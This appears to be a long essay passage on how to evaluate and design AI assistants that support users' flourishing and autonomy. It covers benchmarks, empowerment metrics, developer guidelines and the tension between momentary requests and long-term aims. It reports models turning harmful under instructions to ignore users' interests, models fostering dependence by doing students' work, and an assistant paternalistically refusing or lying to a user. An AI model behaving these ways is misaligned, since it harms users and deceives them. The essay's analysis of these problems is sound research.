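An evaluator therefore has to decide which abilities matter. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) offers a formal model of when an AI system benefits someone. It starts with Sen's notation, in which $Q_i$ is a person's capability set. An AI system is one of her resources, whereas being able to read Spanish is one of her characteristics, which she can develop by practising.

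Where Sen's valuation function gives a single number, London and Heidari's version, $v_i$, gives a separate score for each of the person's life goals, because she may be unwilling to trade one off against another. It represents her informed, considered values. Any other preferences she may act on, such as a strong passing desire, are $u_i$. Her *maximal* lives are the ones that no available alternative beats:

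$$M(Q_i, v_i) = \{\, b \in Q_i : \text{no } b' \in Q_i \text{ has } v_i(b') \succ v_i(b) \,\}$$

$a \succ b$ means that $a$ is at least as good as $b$ for every goal and better for at least one. For example, Omar can make two trips to town a week, each for a day's work or a visit to friends. If his goals are earning money and seeing friends, his maximal weeks are two days' work, two visits, or one of each. The model doesn't rank these, so Omar chooses among them.

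London and Heidari set two necessary conditions for a permissible interaction. First, it must leave the person able to live above a minimum level of the basic capabilities on Nussbaum's list. Second, for every maximal life that was available to her before, she must still have one available that is at least as good for each of her goals. An interaction could remove Omar's option of one visit and no work without breaking the second condition, but it could not remove his option of one of each.

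A permissible system may still do little good. A smart speaker that plays music without a phone gives its owner a new option, but London and Heidari call this a weak benefit if it doesn't advance her plans. A *meaningful* benefit improves a person's basic capabilities or maximal lives, as a bus would if it let Omar make five trips a week. This standard avoids the main problem with counting options, since trivial options add no meaningful benefit.

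The model also separates several ways in which one party can wrong another through an AI system.

| Wrong | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unjustified paternalism | Someone restricts a person's choices for her own good, without adequate grounds | A family monitors an older woman who values privacy above safety |
| Coercion | Someone uses force or threatens to make her worse off | Ransomware locks her files until she pays |
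| Deception | Someone controls what she knows, so that she picks what they want | A device hides how much it records |
| Exploitation | Someone steers her for another party's material gain | A platform profits from use that harms her health |
| Domination | Someone has enough power to get their way whatever she values | Includes unjustified paternalism and exploitation |

The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Telling the older woman exactly what the device records would end the deception, but not the paternalism if her family still insisted on the device. Exploitation can occur without lies or threats.

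London and Heidari think paternalism is occasionally justified. In their example, a man deep in conversation boards the wrong train, and his friend pulls him off. The friend knows where the man wants to go, the man has missed a fact that would change his mind, there is no time to explain, and being pulled off harms him less than the mistake would. An assistant that refused to write Ruth's exercises would not meet these conditions, because it could tell her that she won't learn much this way.

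London and Heidari's model is less useful for judging an assistant that writes a Spanish learner's exercises for her. Both of its conditions concern the options open to her, not the one she takes. Since she could still do the exercises herself, the assistant can meet both conditions while she learns nothing. London and Heidari also treat her values as fixed and leave changes in them to later work, so the model can't assess a system that talks her out of learning Spanish. They designed it as a common vocabulary for ethicists and engineers, not for automatic scoring.

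Other work uses the capability approach to examine who benefits from a system. Lundgard (2020) argued in *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning* that fairness researchers mostly measured how systems distribute resources, which can disadvantage disabled people. Ratti and Graves (2025) apply the approach to audits of medical AI in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*. An auditor identifies which central capability a tool is supposed to expand, then examines the conversion factors that determine whether it does. For instance, an accurate diagnosis does little for a patient who can't take time off work for treatment. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) would value a system by what it adds to people's durable capabilities compared with what would have happened without it. A randomised trial that tested people without the system some months later would come close to measuring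 this.

### Benchmarks for flourishing and autonomy

Such trials are slow and expensive, so several groups score what models write instead. Hilliard and colleagues' Flourishing AI Benchmark, from the technology company Gloo and its partners, has 1,229 questions about character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. About 69% of the questions have a correct answer, and many of these come from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam for language models. The health questions include anatomy, and the questions on meaning include academic philosophy. Language models grade answers to the open-ended questions by checking yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the advice is actionable.

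The score for each area is the geometric mean of three parts: accuracy on the exam questions, grades for the area's open questions, and grades for relevant remarks in answers to other questions. On faith, OpenAI's o3 scored 74, 43 and 25:

$$\sqrt[3]{74 \times 43 \times 25} \approx 43$$

The ordinary average would be 47, so this method penalises a weak part more heavily. In the first results, o3 had the highest overall score, 72, well short of the target of 90. Hilliard and colleagues admit that this target is somewhat arbitrary.

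Much of the difference between models came from the exam questions. On open health questions, o3 scored 92 and Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, scored 88, but on the health exam they scored 78 and 23. The graders rated the two models' advice similarly, so a ranking that places them far apart mostly measures knowledge.

Gloo's *Flourishing AI Initiative Insights Report* (2026) covers 36 models, and the top models now score 83 or 84. The results are not very stable. GPT‑5.1's accuracy on the character exam fell from 83% to 37% between December and June, and changes in the grading models can't explain the drop because the questions have fixed answers. When Gloo also graded the models by a Christian account of flourishing, every model's overall score fell, and the average faith score dropped by 30 points. As with Nussbaum's list, someone has to decide what belongs to a good life before measuring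 it.

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 3,000 simulated requests covering six behaviours, including asking clarifying questions, encouraging learning, and leaving important decisions to the user. The grader, o3, started each reply at 10 points and deducted points for faults. Its grades agreed moderately well with the average of several human graders, and better than the individual human graders agreed with each other. Models averaged 33.5% on encouraging learning, and the best, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 62%. Models typically explained the topic at length and then gave the answer.

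In these learning tests, though, the simulated user has asked for guidance without the answer, whereas Ruth asks for the answer. A model could therefore get full marks on the tests and still write her exercises for her every night.

The benchmarks also use different standards for good support. The Flourishing AI Benchmark gives the lowest score to a reply that is useless because it defers. Sturgeon and colleagues deduct points when a model makes an important decision for the user. A reply that only handed the decision back could therefore do well on their benchmark and badly on the Flourishing AI Benchmark.

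HumaneBench, from the organisation Building Humane Technology, uses 800 scenarios to test how easily instructions can change a model's behaviour. According to ForkLog's *GPT-5 passes human well-being test, Grok 4 fails*, all 15 models behaved acceptably by default, but ten turned harmful when told to disregard people's interests. The four models that kept their prosocial behaviour were GPT‑5, GPT‑5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1. *A new AI benchmark tests whether chatbots protect human wellbeing* (Bellan, 2025) reported that even by default, models tended to encourage dependence rather than help people build skills. These results from late 2025 may not hold for newer models, but they suggest that a company's instructions can matter as much as its choice of model.

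Testing only single replies also misses problems that develop slowly. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes tests of ten models on 809 behaviours in 48,540 simulated multi-turn conversations. The models did worst on learning and skill development, where they showed the desired behaviour in 46% of tests and avoided the undesired behaviour in only 16%. In one conversation, a model began by asking a student for his own ideas and ended by writing the whole essay. The conversations were designed to put models under pressure, so the percentages don't show how often models fail in these ways in ordinary use.

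Scores like these measure what a model writes to a scripted user. Developers can use them to find out before release that a model does students' work for them, but not to show that anyone's life went better, because the same hint may teach one learner, annoy another and make a third give up. MIT Media Lab acknowledges that passing a test of support for agency doesn't show that users become more autonomous. To establish a link between a model's scores and its effects on users, researchers would have to randomly assign people to models with high and low scores and then test those people. Liu and colleagues' finding about hints makes such a link plausible, but they didn't assign anyone to ask for hints.

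### Rewarding an assistant for widening options

A developer could also reward an assistant for increasing what its user can bring about, whatever she wants. Sturgeon and colleagues trace this idea, called *empowerment*, to a 2005 paper by Alexander Klyubin and colleagues. The usual formula is

$$E = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S')$$

where $A$ is the person's action, $S'$ is the state that follows, and $I$ is the mutual information between them, or how much the action tells us about the result. The maximum is over all the ways she could choose her actions. If every action has a certain result, $E$ in bits is just the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results she can bring about.

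Suppose a restaurant in Spain serves 16 dishes and Ruth knows how to order two of them. Her empowerment over dinner is $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. With a translation app she can order any dish, which raises her empowerment to $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits. Empowerment measures her control over the result, so it would be zero if the waiter understood nothing and brought dishes at random, even though she might get any of the 16.

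Unlike ratings, this objective doesn't depend on what Ruth wants, so the assistant gains nothing directly by making her easier to please. It could also serve as a formula for Kanwal and Tran's empowerment constraint.

But empowerment treats all distinguishable results alike. Leila's 21 possible weeks give about 4.4 bits and Omar's six about 2.6, and adding options neither of them cares about would raise both figures. A related measure, power, averages how well a person could achieve many possible goals. This gives some options more weight than others, but the weights depend on the designer's choice of goals, whereas in the capability approach they depend on what the person has reason to value. Someone who uses her savings to move to Spain gives up many options for one she values, and an assistant that maximised empowerment might discourage her.

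The result also depends on whether the developer counts the assistant as part of the person's situation. Ruth has 4 bits with the app and 1 without it. If she learned enough Spanish to order eight dishes, she would have 3 bits without the app. A developer who measures only what she has with the app has no reason to teach her Spanish.

### Scoring Ruth

The table compares five versions of Ruth's year, using invented numbers. In three versions the assistant writes her exercises, and in the other two it gives only hints. The last row repeats the summer rating after she has seen her speaking test result.

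| Measure | Wants Spanish, gets answers | Wants certificate, gets answers | Wants Spanish, gets hints | Wants certificate, gets hints | Gave up on Spanish, gets answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly rating (1–5) | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Summer rating (1–5) | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Life satisfaction (0–10) | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Exercises with the assistant | 95% | 95% | 80% | 80% | 95% |
| Speaking test without it | 20% | 20% | 65% | 60% | 20% |
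| Benchmark score for encouraging learning (0–10) | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Restaurant empowerment, phone off (bits) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Summer rating after seeing her test result (1–5) | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

In the first version, Ruth has come to depend on the assistant in a way she doesn't want, and in the second she has delegated work she is happy to be rid of. Every measure except the last gives both versions the same score, so no combination of the others can distinguish them. Even the gap between her assisted and unaided scores is equally large in both.

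The best pair of measures is Ruth's score on an unaided test and the rating she gives the assistant after seeing that score. A low score with a high rating suggests welcome delegation, while a low score with a low rating suggests unwanted dependence. The rating alone isn't enough because Ruth would give 1 star both if she wanted to learn Spanish but got answers and if she wanted only a certificate but got hints. The test score shows whether she needed more practice or less. The rating needs to follow the test because the Ruth who wanted to learn Spanish gave the assistant 5 stars beforehand, when she thought she was learning.

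This pair still can't distinguish a Ruth who only ever wanted a certificate from one who gave up on fluency because a teacher told her she would never achieve it. It also wouldn't detect a year-long campaign to make her care about certificates. If the developer had recorded her aim when she joined the class, someone could at least see any change and ask her what had happened.

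## Designing assistants around what people endorse

If Ruth's assistant had recorded in September that she wanted to speak Spanish, it could have compared her nightly requests with that aim, but it would still have needed a way to decide what to do when they conflicted. Some developers write instructions for this, and some researchers interview people about their values. Others argue that an assistant should follow the standards of its role instead of anyone's preferences.

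### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to consider five things about the person it is helping.

| Consideration | Anthropic's example |
|---|---|
| Immediate desires | Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from |
| Final goals | Someone who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs |
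| Background standards | The same person probably wants Claude to stick to the programming language they are using |
| Autonomy | If they want the bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can object but should try to do it their way |
| Wellbeing | If they say their boss will fire them unless the code works, Claude might consider whether to address the stress |

Anthropic wants Claude to look for the most plausible reading of a request, ask when the request is truly ambiguous, and avoid assuming too much about what someone "really" wants. It considers Claude overcautious when Claude lectures people who haven't asked for ethical guidance, or gives them a watered-down version of a task without telling them.

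To avoid imposing its own idea of a good life, Anthropic tells Claude to draw on what people have generally learned about being good for one another. Most people think flattery and encouraging isolation are harmful, and moralising is disrespectful. With this approach, Claude does not have to choose a theory of well-being, but it gets little help when a good friend could reasonably act in either of two ways.

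Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to rules, because rules fail in situations nobody foresaw. It accepts that this makes Claude's behaviour harder to predict and evaluate. If Claude wrote Ruth's exercises without knowing why she was taking the class, an outsider would struggle to show that Claude had gone against the constitution.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, which it updated on 29 October 2026. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions and values to act sensibly when their instructions don't cover a situation. The new version has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting agency means strengthening people's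 ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

The Spec also covers requests that people might not endorse on reflection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage about a user who wants to send an angry email. The model can point out that the user might regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". In full-information accounts of well-being, an ideal adviser's verdict determines what is good for a person. The model has a much smaller role, since its prediction affects only what it brings up.

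Mowshowitz summarises the policy as letting people make their own mistakes after warning them. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The angry email seems a fairly easy case, since waiting an hour to send it usually does no harm.

### Whether the models behave as intended

These documents describe the companies' aims. Anthropic asks readers of its constitution announcement to keep the "gap between intention and reality" in mind. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's similar admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

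Anthropic says Claude uses the constitution to write practice conversations and rank possible replies, which the company can then use to train later models. But the large study of potentially disempowering conversations with Claude used data from December 2025, and the HumanAgencyBench tests are older, so neither can show whether the 2026 constitution improved anything. To find out, researchers could give the same requests to otherwise similar models trained with and without it.

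In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it judges ChatGPT's success less by time spent or clicks than by whether people leave having done what they came for. It also considers whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful.

The first of these aims is better than maximising viewing time, but Ruth would count as a success by both standards. She got the answers she came for and returned every night. People may also come back because they are attached to a chatbot, whether or not it helps them. Return visits are good evidence of usefulness only if the company also finds out what people wanted to achieve.

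### Asking people which values are wiser

The companies wrote these documents mostly by themselves, with some outside advice. Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman wanted to build a target for AI training from the considered values of the public. Their method, in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), produces a *moral graph*:

1. A participant reads a difficult message to a chatbot, such as a request for advice about abortion, and says how the chatbot should respond.
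2. A language model interviews the participant about the reasons for that answer. It tries to identify a value, meaning what the person thinks is worth paying attention to when choosing well in that situation, and summarises it on a card.
3. Participants read about someone who moved from acting on one value to acting on another, and say whether that person became wiser.
4. Each such judgement adds an arrow from the first value to the wiser one, for that kind of situation. The values that people judge wisest rise to the top.

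Suppose one card is about giving people firm rules and another is about helping them work out what they believe. If most participants think that moving from the first to the second makes someone wiser, a model should favour the second in that situation. The interview matters because people who disagree about what the chatbot should say may share a value. One participant might want it to advise a woman against an abortion and another might want it to stay neutral, but both might care most that she has somebody to talk to.

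The researchers tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive topics. 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value wasn't judged the wisest. On abortion, the values of women who had sought advice about abortion themselves often ranked highest, although these women had no extra votes.

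Those results are encouraging for a topic on which Americans rarely agree. But they measure how people felt about the process at the time, and people can be pleased with an interview that attributed views to them they hadn't expressed. The study also produced a target without training a model to follow it. And the graph records what a group considers wise, which an individual user might reject. It could help a developer choose a default, but it wouldn't show whether Ruth wants to learn the language or earn the certificate.

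Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and others developed the idea further in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which calls for *thick* models of value. A utility function can record that someone ranks a burger above a salad tonight, but not whether the ranking is a passing urge or part of how she wants to live. A sentence such as "I want to eat well" is closer to a value, but it leaves open what to do at a birthday party. A thick model would have enough structure to separate lasting values from fleeting preferences and apply those values in new situations. It would also represent how people's choices depend on the practices and institutions around them, so the proposal covers companies and governments as well as AI systems.

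The distinction between a person's lasting values and momentary preferences is the right one, but naming it doesn't provide a way to draw it. Someone still has to decide whether a particular wish belongs among those lasting values, and a detailed model of the person could make a wrong decision look well supported.

### Building a reward from a conversation

Whereas the moral graph combines many people's values, Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, used conversation to build a separate reward model for each person. In their first study, 21 people at the University of Waterloo watched a simulated agent collect apples on a small grid where other agents owned some of the orchards. Each participant had to teach the system what counted as respectful behaviour.

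The system, which used GPT‑3.5, showed the participant a few varied examples and asked what was respectful or disrespectful about each one. It then guessed which features the participant was relying on, suggested others, and asked whether they mattered. Participants who changed their minds could go through the examples again. Finally, it asked about the example it was least sure of, using the measure

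$$U = 1 - |p_1 - p_0|$$

where $p_1$ is the probability it gave to "respectful" and $p_0$ the probability it gave to "disrespectful". If these were 0.55 and 0.45, its uncertainty was 0.9, but if they were 0.95 and 0.05, it was only 0.1. The reward model was a language model that read the whole conversation and judged new behaviour in the light of it.

The conversation took about 16 minutes, and participants then labelled 50 new examples themselves. A second study repeated the procedure with nine people and moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. The researchers compared the system with a version that collected explanations without reflective dialogue, and with small neural networks that learned from up to 30 labels per person.

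| Method | Respectful behaviour | Self-driving cars |
|---|---|---|
| With reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Without reflective dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Small network trained on one person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| Small network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The first column shows balanced accuracy, on which guessing would score 50%, so a single model for everybody did no better than chance at predicting what each person found respectful. Participants had mentioned 12 different features, and only one pair of people used exactly the same ones. Participants agreed more about the cars, and there the simple networks did better than the dialogue. However, the networks needed 30 labels per person, while the dialogue used only six examples.

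The advantage of reflection is less certain than the table suggests. Several participants said the system's suggestions had changed what they meant by respect. They labelled the test examples after the dialogue, so part of the system's higher accuracy may have come from predicting views it had helped to form. Blair and colleagues regard this change as refinement, and it may well have been. To check, they would have had to ask participants again some weeks later, preferably after showing them different suggestions.

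A dialogue like this could still be useful to Ruth. A few examples of possible replies might be enough to show that she wants hints on weekdays and answers when she is ill, which she might not have thought to say.

### The standards of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant, however carefully a developer collects them. They accept that a reward based on preferences works for a narrow task such as planning a trip, where people can say how much comfort they would give up to save money. But someone who uses an assistant for years will need help in many different situations, and what they want will change.

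More information wouldn't settle every conflict between a person's earlier and later preferences, such as when she has taken up a new way of life. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an assistant needs a standard for helping someone whose preferences conflict, and that this standard can't be another of that person's preferences.

They propose that a good assistant should admit that it is unsure what the person wants, and shouldn't assume that a preference from one part of her life applies to another. When a choice is hard, it helps her make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It understands that her values can take priority over an immediate request, and it lets those values develop without manipulating them. It also respects other people, so it might talk an angry user out of hurting someone.

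This would change current practice less than it seems. Developers already have raters judge answers against such standards, though they describe the results as preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want society to choose the standards openly, by agreement among the people affected. For example, most users might enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted stories. Adding up users' preferences would favour allowing this, but an agreement could give the copyright holders a veto.

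The standards of a role don't determine how a general-purpose assistant should behave, because "assistant" covers several roles. A waiter and a personal trainer both serve their customers, but only the trainer should mention a customer's diet when she asks for chips. So the user has to tell the assistant which role it is meant to play.

### Guidance that people have agreed to

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) call for developers to build AI systems that actively support flourishing, in ways that users and communities can shape for themselves. The contributors include researchers from Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They compare AI safety with psychology in the years when it mostly studied mental illness. Preventing harm is necessary, they argue, but a model can avoid every listed harm and still do little good.

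To guard against paternalism, they distinguish *consented guidance*, in which a user authorises a system to help her act in line with her higher-order goals, from *technocratic imposition*, in which someone else sets or enforces the goals. A user could also choose a system that simply follows instructions.

Much of the proposal is a research programme. Developers could train models on records of long relationships with users, so that the models learn when to return to an important decision and when to resist a short-term wish that conflicts with a stated long-term goal. They could also design an assistant's memory to give lasting projects priority over impulsive requests. Evaluators could measure whether an assistant helps people complete a task while building their skill to do it alone, which would identify an assistant that writes Ruth's exercises for her.

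Laukkonen and colleagues leave three hard questions open: when a system may resist what a user wants, what should happen if its assessment of her flourishing contradicts her own, and who has the standing to define flourishing. Consent is only a partial answer, because people can regret having given it. A memory that ranks "projects" above "impulses" also needs someone to label each want, and that label may determine the want's priority before the user has a say.

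| Proposal | What it takes in | What it does with it | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' written instructions | A company's account of good behaviour, and the conversation | Trains the model to weigh requests against goals and well-being | Leaves hard cases to the model, and behaviour may not match |
| Moral graph | Interviews and judgements about which values are wiser | Ranks values for each kind of situation | The group's ranking may not be the user's |
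| Thick models of value | Values, and the practices and institutions around them | Separates lasting values from passing wants | Someone must decide which is which |
| Reflective dialogue | One person's comments on examples | Builds a reward model for that person | The dialogue can shape the answers |
| Standards of a role | Public agreement about good assistance | Trains the model to meet those standards | The role may be unclear |
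| Positive alignment | Long-term goals, and consent to guidance | Supports those goals, sometimes against a passing wish | Doesn't settle when resistance is justified |

### The case for doing what people ask

Each of these proposals lets someone besides the user help decide what she wants. There is a good case for relying on the preferences she expresses instead. Anyone can see what Ruth asked for, and if the assistant gives her something else, she can point to her request. She would find it much harder to dispute a company's claim that she would have wanted it on reflection, because the company is predicting a judgment she hasn't made. A company that earns money when she keeps using its product also has a reason to predict that she would endorse using it.

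Companies can rewrite their own standards, too. According to Laukkonen and colleagues, OpenAI used its Spec in December 2025 to tell its models to love humanity and be curious. The October 2026 version dropped both instructions when OpenAI cut style guidance, though Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity isn't a matter of style. The public has some influence over these documents, though it is less direct than a user's influence when making a request. OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people and changed parts of the Spec where their views differed from its policies, but it rejected some of their proposals as too risky.

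*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Most relied on preferences instead of defining values, which the researchers think risks reducing complex cultural ideas to choices between two options. They also warn that people may lose ways to contest the values in these systems as developers replace human raters, who can vote against company standards they dislike, with synthetic data and AI judges.

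These are strong reasons not to let an assistant act on its own prediction of what someone would endorse, but weaker reasons not to let it ask. They also support following people's requests much more than they support training on clicks and ratings, since a user who gives five stars has little idea what the company will do with the rating. What people say about their long-term aims is also an expressed preference. An assistant that remembered Ruth saying in September that she wanted to speak Spanish would respect her preferences at least as fully as one that ignored it.

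### Alice asks for a burger

Designing assistants around what people endorse is difficult because people express different preferences at different times. In Carroll and colleagues' example, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any later request for fast food. In a simpler version, she only tells it in January that she has sworn off fast food, then asks it to order a cheeseburger one Friday evening in March.

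| Response | Who has authority over Friday's dinner |
|---|---|
| Order the burger | Alice on Friday |
| Refuse | Alice in January, as the assistant interprets her |
| Remind her, then do as she says | Alice on Friday, with January in mind |
| Follow a rule she set in advance | Alice in January, within the limits she set |

**Obeying** assumes that the person asking knows best, and she may well. Alice might have finished her diet or be celebrating with friends. Her vow in January might even have been the less considered of the two wishes, if she made it in tears after someone was cruel about her weight. An assistant shouldn't assume that the earlier or healthier wish is the one she endorses. But if she is tired and hungry and will regret it by ten o'clock, obeying satisfies a momentary preference and works against an aim she still has.

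**Refusing** would mean enforcing Alice's resolution, when she only told the assistant about it and never asked it to enforce it. Unlike London and Heidari's man on the wrong train, Alice hasn't missed any fact, and there is plenty of time to talk. She can also order the food herself in two minutes, and a refusal may lead her to stop telling the assistant about her resolutions. Pretending the restaurant was closed would be worse, because it would add a lie.

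**Reminding** Alice of her resolution on Friday leaves the decision with her. Both companies' documents support this approach. Anthropic lets Claude voice a concern and then respect the user's choice about her own life. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI wants its model to check when it expects that someone might not endorse a request on reflection, but not to let what it remembers override the details of the request. A reminder works if Alice has forgotten her resolution or why she made it. It helps less with a craving, because she may remember the resolution and want the burger anyway. If the assistant brings it up every Friday, it is nagging, and if it tells her how disappointed she will be in herself, it is using guilt much as the companion apps did.

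An evaluator's score for the reminder depends on whether the evaluator favors the user's immediate preference or their long-term goal. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) includes a rubric for conversations in which the two conflict. Under this rubric, an assistant gives in if, compared with its first reply, it supports the preference or stops pushing for difficult steps that the goal requires. An assistant that reminded Alice once and then ordered the burger would probably count as giving in. The rubric can detect an assistant that gradually tells people what they want to hear, but it prioritizes the long-term goal from the start.

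Counting regrets doesn't avoid the problem either. Suppose Alice asks for fast food on 100 evenings, and the next morning she would regret 60 of the meals and be glad of the other 40. Always obeying leads to 60 meals she regrets, while always refusing deprives her of 40 she would have been glad of. If a reminder stops half of the regretted orders and none of the others, only 30 evenings go wrong. If it stops only ten of the regretted orders, 50 go wrong, which is worse than refusing. A developer could measure how well reminders work, but relying on the count means deferring to Alice's view the next morning over her views at other times. It also means treating a meal she regrets and a refusal she resents as equally bad.

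**Following a rule Alice set in advance** is different from simply refusing her, because she has already decided what should happen on evenings like this. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) explains why people want such rules. Those who know that they give in to temptation will give something up to restrict their own choices, for instance by not keeping junk food at home, while those who expect their circumstances to change will give something up to keep their options open. People who foresee neither problem won't make either sacrifice. If Alice asked for the rule without pressure, that is evidence that she foresaw Friday's request and didn't want it to count.

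An assistant can also keep to a plan more reliably than Alice can, as Carroll and colleagues point out, provided she can't switch it off. If she can cancel the plan the moment she wants a burger, the assistant does little more than a reminder would. If she can never cancel it, she is stuck with what she wanted in January, much as a system trained on someone's initial preferences can lock those preferences in.

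Alice could agree that cancelling her food rule takes effect the next morning, which would stop a craving from overturning it but still let her change her mind after thinking it over. If she cancels it on Friday night and still wants a cheeseburger on Saturday, the assistant should order one. When she sets the rule, the assistant should ask about exceptions such as birthdays and travel. It should never enforce the rule in an emergency, such as if she has diabetes and needs sugar quickly. Every few months, it should also ask her, when she isn't hungry, whether she still wants the rule.
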